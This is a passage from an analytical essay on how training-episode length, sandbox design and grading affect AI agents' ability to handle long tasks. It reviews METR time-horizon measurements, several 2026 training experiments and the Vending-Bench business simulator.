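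The last column matters for learning small habits because detecting a habit that raises the success rate by one percentage point takes about 20,000 attempts with it and 20,000 without it, as calculated earlier. Running 256 attempts at a time, the trainer could collect those 40,000 attempts in about five hours with two-minute episodes, 13 days with two-hour episodes and 78 days with 12-hour episodes.

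Trainers can avoid some of the waiting. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a service that supplies sandboxes for agent training, describes asynchronous training, in which the model learns from groups of attempts that have finished while others continue. The model can then be updated much more often than once per episode, but it learns from attempts made by older versions of itself. If it is updated every ten minutes, it will have changed twelve times by the time a two-hour attempt is scored. With 12-hour attempts it will have changed 72 times, and the training would be correcting mistakes that the current model may no longer make.

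Liu and colleagues' agent can take more than 12 hours to reproduce a paper. They say this makes training on complete attempts "infeasible", so they set a fixed time limit. All the attempts then started and stopped together, so the scoring system received its work all at once while the machines that ran the agents sat idle. To use those machines, they began the next round's attempts during scoring and let any unfinished ones continue into the round after that. One attempt may therefore contain actions by two versions of the model.

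Long episodes also keep sandboxes in use for longer. A batch of 256 two-minute attempts uses about 8.5 sandbox-hours, while a batch of 256 12-hour attempts uses 3,072. Each sandbox needs memory, storage and a processor, and the computers running the model must be ready to respond whenever the agent finishes a command. *Sandman* notes that an attempt waiting for a slow sandbox to start still occupies one of the trainer's limited slots, which can reduce the number of attempts completed. An agent waiting two days for a manager's approval would also occupy a slot.

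The context window also limits episodes. When it is full, a trainer can end the attempt or let the harness shorten the history. Liu and colleagues cut each of their agent's histories into overlapping pieces for training because the histories outgrow the window. In their preliminary training on examples from a stronger model, every piece begins with the task and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by a stretch of the later work. The model therefore learns from work far into a run, with only part of the earlier history in its context. This preliminary training increased the average length of the agent's runs from 115 turns to 733.

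Grading also gets harder as tasks get longer. To grade a software repair, the trainer runs tests, and the recipes above allow two to ten minutes for this. A reproduced research paper has no such tests, so Liu and colleagues ask another language model to judge the code against a detailed list of criteria, which multiplies the number of model calls. Garg points out that the record of a long attempt may not fit in the judge's context window, and suggests storing it in a database that the judge can search.

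A judge may also need information that isn't in the record. In Garg's example, an agent repairs a failed software deployment and starts it again. The record shows that the agent requested the new deployment, but the judge has to read the server's logs to learn whether it worked. That check takes minutes. For the agent that orders parts, the trainer would have to wait three weeks to check whether the right goods arrived.

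### What can go wrong in a fresh container

The usual training environment for software agents leaves little room for obstacles that take a long time to appear. *Sandman*, which draws on 122 production training runs on a well-known set of software repairs, describes the sequence. The trainer builds a sandbox from a stored image of the code at one fixed version, and the agent runs commands and edits files there. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its code changes, applies them in a second sandbox built from the same image, runs the tests and releases both sandboxes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes an environment that also has no internet access. Its agent trained on about 280 repairs and was rewarded only for passing the tests.

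Accumulated state drift can occur in such an environment, but only on a small scale. Within an hour, an agent can leave half-finished edits in several files, start a process and never stop it, or trust a test result from before its latest change. If these mistakes break the code, the agent loses its reward. But most other side effects never reach the grader, because only the agent's code changes carry over to the second sandbox. Background processes, clutter outside the code folder and misleading notes are left behind, so the agent gains nothing by cleaning them up.

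Running the tests in the second sandbox penalizes one kind of side effect. If a repair works only because the agent installed an extra package, the tests fail in the second sandbox, which lacks that package, so the agent has a reason to avoid depending on it. Designers could check for other side effects in the same way if they thought of them in advance. No such check can expose damage that builds up across jobs, because the stored image replaces the workspace before the next job begins.

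Agents meet resource exhaustion more often in training than the other three obstacles. They can run out of tokens, context or time in any of the recipes above that limits them. *OpenThoughts-Agent* also gives zero reward to attempts that run out of memory, and its sandboxes have only 2 GB of storage, which installing one large machine-learning library could fill. These shortages develop within minutes, though, soon after the action that caused them. A log file growing by 20 MB an hour would take about 100 hours to fill the same disk, and by then the agent would have taken thousands of other actions.

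How a training recipe handles a full context window also affects what the agent learns. With compaction disabled, as in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, an agent can learn to use the window efficiently, but it gets no practice at continuing from a summary of its own earlier work. An agent on a job of several days would need to do this repeatedly.

A command that hangs is like an unresponsive supplier, but on a much shorter timescale. The harness stops a command after one minute in *SWE-MiniSandbox* and after five in *Maco-RL*, and the agent must then try something else. This teaches the agent not to wait forever. Deciding whether to follow up with a supplier after one day or three is a different skill, because the agent has to weigh the delay against the annoyance of another message and may not learn for some time whether it chose well.

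Some recipes, such as *OpenThoughts-Agent*, exclude attempts from training when they are interrupted by a temporary network or sandbox fault. This is sensible, since the agent did not cause the fault and penalising it would add noise. But a business agent has to work with services that fail temporarily, and an order that times out halfway through can introduce errors into its records.

In a fresh container, an agent's assumptions become stale only through its own actions. For example, an agent might note that a function starts at line 200, insert ten lines above it and then edit the wrong place. Longer experiments allow subtler mistakes. An agent reproducing a research paper may start an hour-long computation, change the code while it runs, and later credit the result to the new code. In both cases, the agent had all the information it needed to avoid the mistake. By contrast, an agent can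 learn that a supplier has changed a price only by checking again. With a fixed version of the code and no internet connection, checking again always returns the same answer, so training rewards an agent that checks once and moves on.

Circumstances cannot change in this design unless someone writes the changes into the task. Nobody else edits the code, no customer revises the request, and no outside service updates its interface. Designers seal the sandbox to keep the agent from finding the answer online or causing harm. *What Broke & Why* also recommends blocking dangerous commands, because an agent allowed to type any command will eventually try them. Fixed conditions also make the eight attempts at a task comparable.

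An environment that checked the work only once would miss some failures, even if it reproduced real conditions exactly. The tests run as soon as the agent stops, so a repair that slowly leaks memory gets the same reward as a sound one. The Patriot missile system's clock, whose error grew the longer it ran, would likewise have passed any hour-long test.

### A 16-hour horizon

Measured ability seems to exceed these limits. In May 2026, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". That is at least eight times the two-hour limit Liu and colleagues started with, and at least sixteen times the limit in *Maco-RL*. If models that practise for an hour or two can complete 16-hour tasks, short practice would appear to be working as the AI laboratories hoped.

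However, the 16 hours are human working time, while the training limits are machine time. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a 16-hour task in a little over three hours, which is within the longest limit that Liu and colleagues used. Garg's company, which builds training environments, also reports that its finance tasks take people an average of 15 hours, based on a sample of 50. If both were expressed in the same unit, the gap between training and measured ability might be small or nonexistent.

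The comparison also sets one developer's model against other groups' training recipes. Determining whether Claude Mythos Preview can handle tasks longer than those it trained on would require knowing the length of its own training episodes. Its score could reflect strong generalization from short episodes or training on long ones.

Even if the model did go far beyond its training, METR's tasks would provide little evidence of how it handles slow obstacles. METR (2026) describes the suite as meant to capture the skills needed for research and software engineering. Each task is self-contained, so an agent can finish it without waiting for a colleague or noticing that a price has changed. Ord observed that the tasks also have generous resource limits. An agent could therefore improve from one hour to 16 hours on this scale without handling an assumption made stale by outside changes.

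A 50% success rate is also too low for much practical work. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about three to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's chart as showing four, and other reports give about three. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five. If the agent attempted five such jobs in a row, each with an 80% chance of success and each dependent on the last, it would complete all five only about a third of the time.

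### How precise the horizons are

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that the model fails, and METR reported in January that its enlarged suite already had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the fitted curve depends heavily on the few failures, and a small change in those can move the horizon by hours.

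The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for this. METR's original analysis averages the times of only the people who succeeded at a task, treats that average as exact, and uses an estimate for tasks that nobody finished. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could correspond to a true horizon of anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

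The trend was much more robust, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. One untested possibility is that METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. Present evidence supports rapid growth in ability on these tasks fairly well, but the exact length of task that a model can do remains uncertain.

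Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. He used a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from right and wrong answers. He then compared each task's difficulty with the time people needed. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of the time.

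In Fithian's analysis, raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some early growth in horizons came in a range where longer tasks were barely harder, so it gives little support to the idea that practice on short tasks teaches models to handle long ones. The later growth is better evidence because longer tasks were harder in that range, but the analysis does not show whether the added length or a need for more knowledge made them harder.

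### Newer tasks and real work

METR updated its measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one new task, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Even so, METR rates newer models as "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

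Longer tasks address the shortage of failures at the top of the scale. Open-ended tasks test judgment about what is worth doing, which a program's final check cannot test. Neither kind of task necessarily requires an agent to work over a long period. A model can design a poor evaluation in one sitting for reasons unrelated to stale facts or a cluttered workspace, so the weak results on judgment do not show that long-horizon obstacles cause agents to fail.

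Work inside AI companies is closer to the conditions in which such obstacles form. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate on the shorter tasks was still below 50%, although METR's measure suggested that models could complete 16-hour tasks half the time.

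From such data, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He concludes that the well-known charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

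The size of the gap is evidence against reading "16 hours" as the length of an ordinary job that an agent can take over, but it is weak evidence of what causes the gap. METR's reference times come from people with general skill in a field, and Naam reports estimates that a specialist in the particular problem may be up to ten times as fast, which alone could turn 16 hours into 1.6. Real requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks, and their results are harder to check. Obstacles that appear only over long horizons may contribute, but overall success rates cannot separate their effect from these other causes.

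OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work is weak evidence in the other direction. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, against 35% for launching runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. This may be because an agent can monitor a run through brief checks, each of which starts by reading the current logs, so it does not have to remember much or trust its old notes. Monitoring may therefore suit agents that practise in short, static episodes, even though a training run lasts a long time and can develop faults while the agent watches.

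## Experiments that vary the length of training and test on longer tasks

Unlike outsiders judging Claude Mythos Preview, researchers who train their own models know how long the training episodes were, and can vary the length and compare results. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with small open models. One question is whether a model trained only on shorter tasks can succeed on longer ones, which is called horizon generalization. In one study, shorter training episodes led to better results on long tasks. In another, a model that had mastered four-step tasks failed every sixteen-step task.

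### More steps under the same rules

A longer task usually differs from a shorter one in more than length, since it may also need more knowledge or a more complicated plan. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate length by building tasks in which the rules for choosing the next move stay the same and only the number of moves changes. They lengthened 9×9 Sudoku puzzles by leaving more cells empty. They also used Rush Hour, a sliding-vehicle puzzle, and a simulated web shop. Their main agent was the open model Qwen3-1.7B.

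Longer horizons alone made reinforcement learning unstable. labindex's entry on the study, *horizon length*, describes the result as "catastrophic collapse". Kim and colleagues blame the two difficulties that theory predicts: the agent has more chances to go wrong before it earns any reward, and it is hard to tell from a single final score which move mattered.

Two changes made training stable again. One let the agent bundle several steps into a single action, which in Sudoku could mean filling several cells at once. The other broke the goal into subgoals. Models trained with these shorter horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks, with no further training.

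This is evidence of horizon generalization, but the comparison favours training on shorter horizons. Training at full length was unstable, so a model could beat the models trained that way without being good at long tasks. Kim and colleagues say only that shorter horizons are "related to" better generalization. Bundling actions also reduces the number of decisions in the task, which may account for part of the gain. A Sudoku grid with more empty cells also gives the player fewer clues, so it is hard to change the length without changing anything else.

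Agents can also take more steps than a task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the one a run takes, and notes that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation run. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) measured this on Sudoku puzzles that need at least 15 moves. As training with GRPO went on, the agent took more unnecessary turns, while an agent trained with the paper's method stayed close to the shortest solution. The GRPO agent chose its moves more randomly during training, which may explain some of the difference.

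Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, give a formula that helps explain why length makes this kind of training so fragile. As noted earlier, GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, is

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

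The table shows the formula's results for tasks of three lengths, assuming an agent gets each step right 70% of the time and cannot undo a mistake.

| Steps needed | One attempt succeeds | A group of 8 is mixed | Attempts needed for an 80% chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 77% | 9 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 20% | 57 |
| 15 | 0.5% | 3.7% | 339 |

On the longest task, the agent would learn nothing from most groups of eight attempts. When one attempt did succeed, the learning signal would be erratic because GRPO scales scores within each group. The success would get a weight of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so a single lucky run would dominate the update.

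Kim and colleagues respond by shortening the task, which raises $p$, while Pu and colleagues keep the hard tasks and raise $n$. In Pu and colleagues' example, a task that the agent solves 5% of the time gives a mixed group 34% of the time with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. They argue that researchers who drop such tasks as harmful are mistaking a shortage of attempts for a problem with the tasks. But the compute needed for extra attempts grows quickly with task length. In the table, the 15-step task needs about 38 times as many attempts as the 5-step task, and each attempt is three times as long. Adding attempts is unlikely to be enough for a job that takes several days.

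### From four steps to sixteen

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, tested transfer from short to long tasks more directly. Their agents processed tables of data by sorting rows, filtering them or selecting columns, and each step produced a new table that a later step needed. Before every step, the prompt showed all the tables so far and two candidate operations, one of them correct. The agents were trained with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, on worked examples that gave the right action at each step.

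A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained only on four-step tasks completed 20 out of 20 new four-step tasks, 5 out of 20 eight-step tasks and none of 20 sixteen-step tasks. Versions trained on eight-step and sixteen-step tasks completed 20 and 17 out of 20 at those lengths. Training on longer tasks took no more examples. Every version saw 800 single-action examples, which made up only 50 complete tasks for the sixteen-step version.

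Compounding errors do not seem to fully explain the weaker results on longer tasks. Nie and colleagues also tested the model by restoring a correct state before each step and asking only for the next action. On steps after the fourth, the model chose correctly 69% of the time in eight-step tasks but 50% of the time in sixteen-step tasks, which is about what guessing between the two candidates would achieve.

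The model also failed to recover from its mistakes. A wrong call left the tables unchanged, and the agent had twice as many calls as the task needed, so an agent that tried the other operation after each rejection would always have finished. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with no training on these tasks did much better, completing 16 of 20 sixteen-step tasks even though it made at least one rejected call in each. So the smaller model's failure may be weak evidence of how the largest models would do.

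Nie and colleagues traced much of the problem to how the prompt presents the state of the work. Tables accumulate during a task, so by the fifteenth step the prompt contains many more of them than it ever does in a four-step task. They tested a compact view that included the contents of only the tables needed for the next step and listed the others by name. With this view and no retraining, the model that had learned four-step tasks completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of 20 sixteen-step tasks.

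The compact view gave the model a substantial hint, because the software used the correct answer to choose which tables to display. When the researchers named the relevant tables in both views, the model completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step tasks with the full view and 19 with the compact one, so the hint accounts for part of the gain. In the same set of tests, the model completed no tasks under a simpler rule that displayed only the two newest tables without needing the answer.

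The way the prompt displayed the work mattered even when task length stayed the same. Models trained on sixteen-step tasks in the compact view completed 50 of 50 new tasks in that view and none of 50 in the full view, in each of three training runs. Models trained with only the two newest tables in view completed 38 to 44 of 50 tasks in that view and 2 of 50 in the full view. A harness that shortens an agent's history may therefore work well only if the agent has trained with the same kind of shortening. The amount of text does not fully explain the results, since adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step tasks more than quadrupled the prompt's length but only reduced completions from 8 of 20 to 7.

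The result for transfer across lengths comes from one trained model and 20 tasks at each length. Five successes in 20 are consistent with a true success rate between about 11% and 47%. Chance is still unlikely to explain the sharp decline, since the same model completed every four-step task and no sixteen-step task.

The researchers also trained the 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments. After training on tasks of at most 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 short test runs but only 5 of 30 runs on tasks of 41 to 100 actions. This looks like the same failure in a larger model, but the long tasks were also of different kinds, so length may not be the cause. Adding longer tasks to the training raised the share of correct individual actions from 70% to 82%, but completed runs fell from 46 of 90 to 27.

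### Why the two results differ

The two studies compare short practice with different alternatives. In the work of Kim and colleagues, training on long tasks went badly, so short practice was compared with a weak alternative. In the table tasks of Nie and colleagues, the examples supplied the right answer at every step, so longer training went well and short practice did poorly by comparison. Nie and colleagues point out that their design does not test exploration or assigning credit to individual steps, the difficulties that Kim and colleagues blame for the instability of training on long tasks. Long tasks can be hard to learn from a final score even where skills from short tasks fail to carry over.

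The tasks also differ in how the agent's input changes with length. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells whether 5 or 15 are empty, so a model that can fill the next cell in a short puzzle gets similar input in a long one. In the table tasks, new objects accumulate, and the later prompts are unlike any in four-step training.

An earlier paper, *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offers a way to say when short practice should be enough. It studies agents that learn to reach a goal, and links success at greater distances to a property called invariance to planning. An agent has this property if it takes the same action when heading for a distant goal $g$ as it would when heading for a waypoint $w$ on the way there. In symbols,

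$$\pi(s, g) = \pi(s, w).$$

If this holds, a long task is a series of short ones that the agent already knows how to do. The tasks in both studies fit this pattern, since the right operation on a table does not depend on how many steps remain. But the small model's choices did depend on the number of steps remaining, or on something that changes with it, so the structure of the task did not guarantee that the model would choose correctly.

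With some slow obstacles, the best action can depend on how much work is still to come, as in the earlier example of tidying a workspace before a cut-off. An agent that perfectly transferred these habits from short tasks would then do the wrong thing on longer ones.

### Longer time limits or more training

Liu and colleagues worked with tasks that take hours, whereas Sudoku moves and table operations take seconds. They tested their agent on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and a judge model scores the resulting code out of 100. The table lists the agent's average score after preliminary training on long example runs and after each stage of reinforcement learning.

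| Training so far | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.63 | |
| Plus long example runs | 55.92 | 17.29 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 | 1.37 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 | 1.36 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 | 3.94 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that longer limits help the agent handle delayed rewards. The comparison cannot establish this, because the model with the six-hour limit had also been through the earlier stages, and the extra training could explain the gain equally well. One control model could have kept the two-hour limit for the same number of updates. Another could have matched the total computing time, since a six-hour attempt uses three times as much as a two-hour one.

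The scores for individual papers also vary a great deal. The three reinforcement-learning stages scored 61, 31 and 64 on one paper and 39, 72 and 47 on another. A single paper, whose score rose from 1 to 36, accounts for about a third of the average gain between the two-hour and six-hour stages. The agent had scored 43 on that paper before reinforcement learning began, so the rise only reversed most of an earlier drop. Treating the 20 papers as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 13 points for the whole gain from reinforcement learning. Some improvement is likely, but these results provide little evidence about whether longer episodes caused it.

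The largest gain came from training on the long example runs, after which the agent's average run lasted 8.9 hours, up from 1.5. Examples can evidently teach a model to keep working, even when it trains on them in pieces.

Gains on other benchmarks were small, and none was clearly larger than chance would produce. With the full training, the model solved 314 of 500 software repairs, up from 304 before reinforcement learning; 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, up from 7; and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. It matched or beat the median human result in 6 of 22 machine-learning competitions, up from 5. Liu and colleagues estimate that the software and command-line tasks are about a tenth as long as PaperBench's, so they test whether training on long tasks helps on shorter ones, which is the reverse of horizon generalization.

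PaperBench's grading also misses many problems that could arise over a long run. The judge reads the code but does not run it. A clean-up command deletes stray files before grading, so an agent could leave a cluttered workspace after 12 hours without losing points.

*AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison closer to the one missing from PaperBench, though at a much smaller scale. On an information-search task, it compares three agents, each trained for about 300 steps with a limit on the number of rounds in which it could act and receive a result. One agent had a limit of five rounds, another had a limit of ten, and the third had a limit that rose during training. Training with the five-round limit was stable, but the agent's performance levelled off. The ten-round limit allowed more exploration but often led to collapse, with the agent repeating useless actions.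 The rising limit eventually gave the best results.

Since the number of training steps was about the same, the agent's advantage over the one limited to five rounds did not come from a longer training run. It may have come partly from the extra interaction in each step. Reinforcement learning as a whole, not the schedule alone, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the search tasks from 18.8% to 38.2%.

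The success of a rising limit seems to conflict with another finding, which labindex reports from Kim and colleagues, that extending the horizon again during training eventually caused collapse. One possible reason is that an agent can finish before reaching a round limit if the task allows it, whereas a longer Sudoku puzzle requires more correct moves. Both limits in *AgentGym-RL* are also very low, and an agent that learns to use ten rounds well has learned little about using a thousand.

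### How much of a long example to copy

Long examples helped a lot on PaperBench, which raises the question of whether a model should train on the full length of every example. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate about 59,000 runs by a stronger model working at the command line. Four versions trained on the same runs, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Each version then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, eight times.

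| | 4K tokens | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in all 8 attempts | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Successes after recovering from a failure | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Raising the supervised length from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens improved every measure of success, and most of the additional successes came from runs in which something failed and the agent recovered. This fits the idea that recovery happens late in a run, so a short cut-off removes it from the training data. Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens added more than 15 hours of training and did not further increase the number of successful attempts.

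The researchers explain the plateau with a bound on how well a model imitates its teacher over a complete run of $T$ decisions when it has trained on only the first $H$:

$$L_T(\hat\pi_H) - L_T(\pi_T^{*}) \;\le\; B(H) + \sqrt{2}\,\Gamma M \sqrt{\frac{C(H) + \log(2/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The left side is the gap in imitation error between the trained model $\hat\pi_H$ and the best model available, $\pi_T^{*}$. The first term, $B(H)$, is the error from not training on later decisions, and it shrinks as $H$ grows. The second term grows with $C(H)$, the complexity of what the model must learn, and shrinks as the number of examples $N$ increases. $\Gamma$ and $M$ are constants, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Late stages of a run are more varied than early ones because runs diverge over time, so the same 59,000 examples cover them less well. Under this explanation, the best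 length depends on the amount of data, and a larger dataset should make longer examples worthwhile.

However, the bound concerns imitation error and does not explain a change in the agent's behavior. Dang and colleagues describe the 4,000-token model as giving up too early and the 16,000-token model as persisting too long. Successful runs averaged 10.8 rounds of interaction for the 12,000-token model and 12.7 for the 16,000-token model, which had no more successes. This evidence is only suggestive because it leaves out the failed runs, where pointless persistence would matter most. If their description is right, an agent that copies long runs may learn that long runs are normal without learning when to stop.

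The researchers then trained on the 8,000-token versions first and continued with only some of the longer material, keeping the continuations that the partly trained model found most likely. Using the most likely three-quarters of the 16,000-token continuations raised successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using the most likely half gave 122 and cut total training time by 23%. But using the least likely half gave 120, and the difference from 122 is within the variation between evaluations. The two-stage schedule may therefore matter more than the choice of examples.

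Selecting the likeliest continuations could affect how an agent handles slow obstacles, which these tests do not measure. The partly trained model would probably assign a low probability to a continuation in which something unusual happens, such as a service changing its behavior midway. This selection would then remove the rare events that an agent most needs to see. The training data already excluded runs that the stronger model had failed to complete.

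Dang and colleagues also changed only the length of the training examples. Training on more of a long run helped up to a point, but they did not sort the test tasks by length, so the results don't show how well the agent would do on runs much longer than its examples.

### The weight of a long attempt in the training update

Even when long attempts are part of the training, the arithmetic of the update can reduce their influence. Pu and colleagues found this problem in a common way of averaging the loss, the quantity that the training algorithm tries to reduce. The algorithm first averages over the tokens in each attempt and then averages over attempts. A token in an attempt of length $|o_i|$, in a batch of $n$ attempts, therefore gets a weight of

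$$\frac{1}{n\,|o_i|}.$$

Suppose a batch contains 31 attempts of 1,000 tokens and one of 20,000 tokens. In the long attempt, the agent notices that a call to a supplier failed and spends 500 tokens correcting the record. If the algorithm averages over the tokens within each attempt and then across attempts, the correction gets 0.08% of the total weight. If it instead averages over all the tokens in the batch, the correction gets about 1%, more than twelve times as much. The first method steers the agent towards the short attempts it already makes and weakens what it learns from recovering from an error in a long one.

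Pu and colleagues pool all the tokens that the agent itself wrote, so each counts equally. They say little about one drawback of this change. In the example, the long attempt now makes up 39% of the total weight, so if it fails, the update discourages all its actions more strongly, including the sensible correction. Pooling therefore still depends on the final score being a good guide to what the agent did right.

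They also object to the common practices of shortening horizons and capping how much the agent can write in each turn. Shortening horizons deprives the agent of complete attempts that include its own mistakes and recoveries, and per-turn caps tend to cut off the same kind of attempt. For these reasons, they limit only the agent's total output and let it learn how to divide its reasoning between turns.

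With these changes and larger groups of attempts, a 14-billion-parameter model ranked first in February 2026 on the leaderboard of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday applications. It completed 86.9% of the normal test tasks and 67.6% of the harder ones, over 50 percentage points more than before training. The same principles raised another model's score on software repairs by 16.6 points. These results are for the whole method and don't isolate the effect of the new averaging.

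The AppWorld method gives the agent a larger budget of turns and context at test time than in training, which requires some generalization to longer horizons. Pu and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra turns helped untrained agents little. Xi and colleagues similarly found that models not trained with their method gained from more rounds at first and then levelled off. Training may therefore teach agents to use a larger budget, at least when it is a few times the training budget and the task is of a familiar kind.

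### What the experiments hold fixed

In all this work, length means the amount of agent activity, measured in steps, tokens, rounds or hours of computing. Chen and colleagues sort research on long tasks by where an agent carries its progress: within one context window, within one task through a harness that persists beyond the window, or across tasks and sessions. The PaperBench experiments belong to the second group, the others are close to the first, and none belongs to the third.

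No study varied elapsed time separately from the amount of work. Even on PaperBench, the hours passed because the agent was reading, coding or running experiments. None of the agents had to wait two days for a manager's decision and then resume with old information. Doubling the number of Sudoku moves or table operations does not make any fact in the prompt more likely to be out of date.

The studies also did not vary how much state survives from one task to the next. The software behind *AgentGym-RL* resets each environment before a task begins, and Liu and colleagues destroy each sandbox after one use. Nie and colleagues let tables accumulate within a task, which resembles the growth of a workspace, but their software rejects wrong calls before they can damage anything, so their agents never had to work out which of their own records was wrong. They say that repairing destructive errors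 is outside their setting.

The environments in these experiments also change only when the agent acts. *AgentGym-RL* formally defines the next state as a deterministic function of the current state and the agent's action, so a supplier, for example, could not raise a price while the agent is thinking. Extending the limit from ten rounds to ten thousand would not change this.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates why counting actions can miss what determines a run's outcome. One run contained 98 agent actions over 22 minutes, but its outcome depended on two changes to outside systems, a renamed account and a message sent to the wrong person. An agent could practise on 98-action tasks in a sealed sandbox indefinitely without meeting either problem.

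## Simulated tasks that compress months into hours

The training experiments left out waiting and outside change, but a simulator can supply both without taking weeks. The program keeps a clock and a list of dated future events. When the agent decides to wait, the program moves the clock to the next event, applies its consequences and returns control to the agent. For the agent that orders parts, the manager's two-day delay and the three-week delivery would each pass in a fraction of a second, and only the model's reading and writing would take real time. A researcher can also replay the same months as often as necessary, which is impossible with a real business. Developers use some simulators for training, but the ones described here are used as tests.

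### A vending machine on a fast clock

The best-known example is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders stock by email. It also directs a second model, which stands in for a person at the machine and can fill it, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row.

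GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies overnight, drawing on web searches about the real companies. A formula calculates customers' purchases from a reference price, a normal sales volume and a price elasticity, which GPT-4o also sets for each product. The elasticity is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price, so at an elasticity of −2, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise. The agent's score is its net worth at the end, counting unsold goods at their wholesale price.

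Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours. The longest covered 222 simulated days, so if it took ten hours, simulated time passed about 530 times as fast as real time. The token count overstates the demand on the model's memory, because the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens at each turn. A thousand turns of that size come to 30 million tokens, so most of the total was probably recent text that the model reread. To recall anything older, the agent had to write notes and look them up.

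Each part of the job is easy, but results varied widely between runs of the same model. The table covers six of the nine models, with five runs each.

| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day the 30,000-token window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
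| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

A person who had never seen the task finished with $844 in a single five-hour attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more than twice that, but two of its five runs did not increase its net worth, and in at least one it sold nothing.

### One late delivery

Most of the collapses began on the expected delivery date given in a wholesaler's confirmation email. The agent told its helper to fill the machine that morning, but the goods arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem.

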